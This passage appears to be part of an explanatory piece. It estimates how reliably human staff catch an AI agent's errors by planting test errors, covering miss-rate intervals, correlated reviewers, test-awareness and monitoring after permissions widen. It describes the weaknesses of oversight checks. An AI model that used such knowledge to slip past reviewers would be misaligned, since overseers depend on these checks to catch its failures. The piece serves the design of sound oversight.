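| Errors caught out of 100 | Estimated miss rate | 95% interval | Uncaught failures per 1,000 actions |
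|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 15% | 9% to 24% | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.18) |
| 90 | 10% | 5% to 18% | 0.50 (0.25 to 0.88) |
| 95 | 5% | 2% to 11% | 0.25 (0.08 to 0.56) |

With 90 caught, the true figure could easily be above the limit. A cautious company would require the whole interval to be below 0.6, so the staff would have to catch at least 95. If they do miss 10%, the company would need roughly 1,000 planted errors to show that they meet the rule.

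The failure rate is also uncertain. If the audit found 10 failures in 2,000 actions, the true rate could be from about 2.4 to 9.2 per 1,000. Including both sources of error widens the range for 90 caught to about 0.2 to 1.2.

These intervals assume that each planted error is an independent test, which is doubtful when the same people answer several. For example, if 20 reviewers get five errors each, 18 might catch all five and two might catch none. Together they would catch 90 of the 100 errors, even though two of them aren't supervising at all. This result is closer to 20 independent observations than to 100, and the share of such reviewers in a larger workforce could be anywhere from 1% to 32%. Reporting results for each person would reveal who isn't supervising, but it would also involve the surveillance that Mitchell and colleagues worried about.

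Planting errors also changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. If one request in ten were a planted error, reviewers would soon become more alert and do better than usual. To keep planted errors as rare as real ones, the company would have to spread the 100 it plants over 20,000 actions, or 1,000 for each of the 20 reviewers. Reviewers may learn what planted errors look like, or start to assume that anything alarming is a test. The planted errors must therefore resemble real ones, including those that only someone who knows the earlier steps could recognise. The company also has to count needless refusals, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch all 100 planted errors.

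The hardest problem is that the test is run before the step, while the risk depends on how well staff supervise after it. If the new permission lets some actions run without review, the miss rate for those actions becomes 100%, whatever the staff scored on the test. The company should then apply the limit to the agent's own failure rate on those actions. Where people still review the work, the company has to plant errors again some weeks after the change and withdraw the permission if the miss rate is too high. It could widen permissions for a random half of the staff first and compare the two halves to measure the step's effect.
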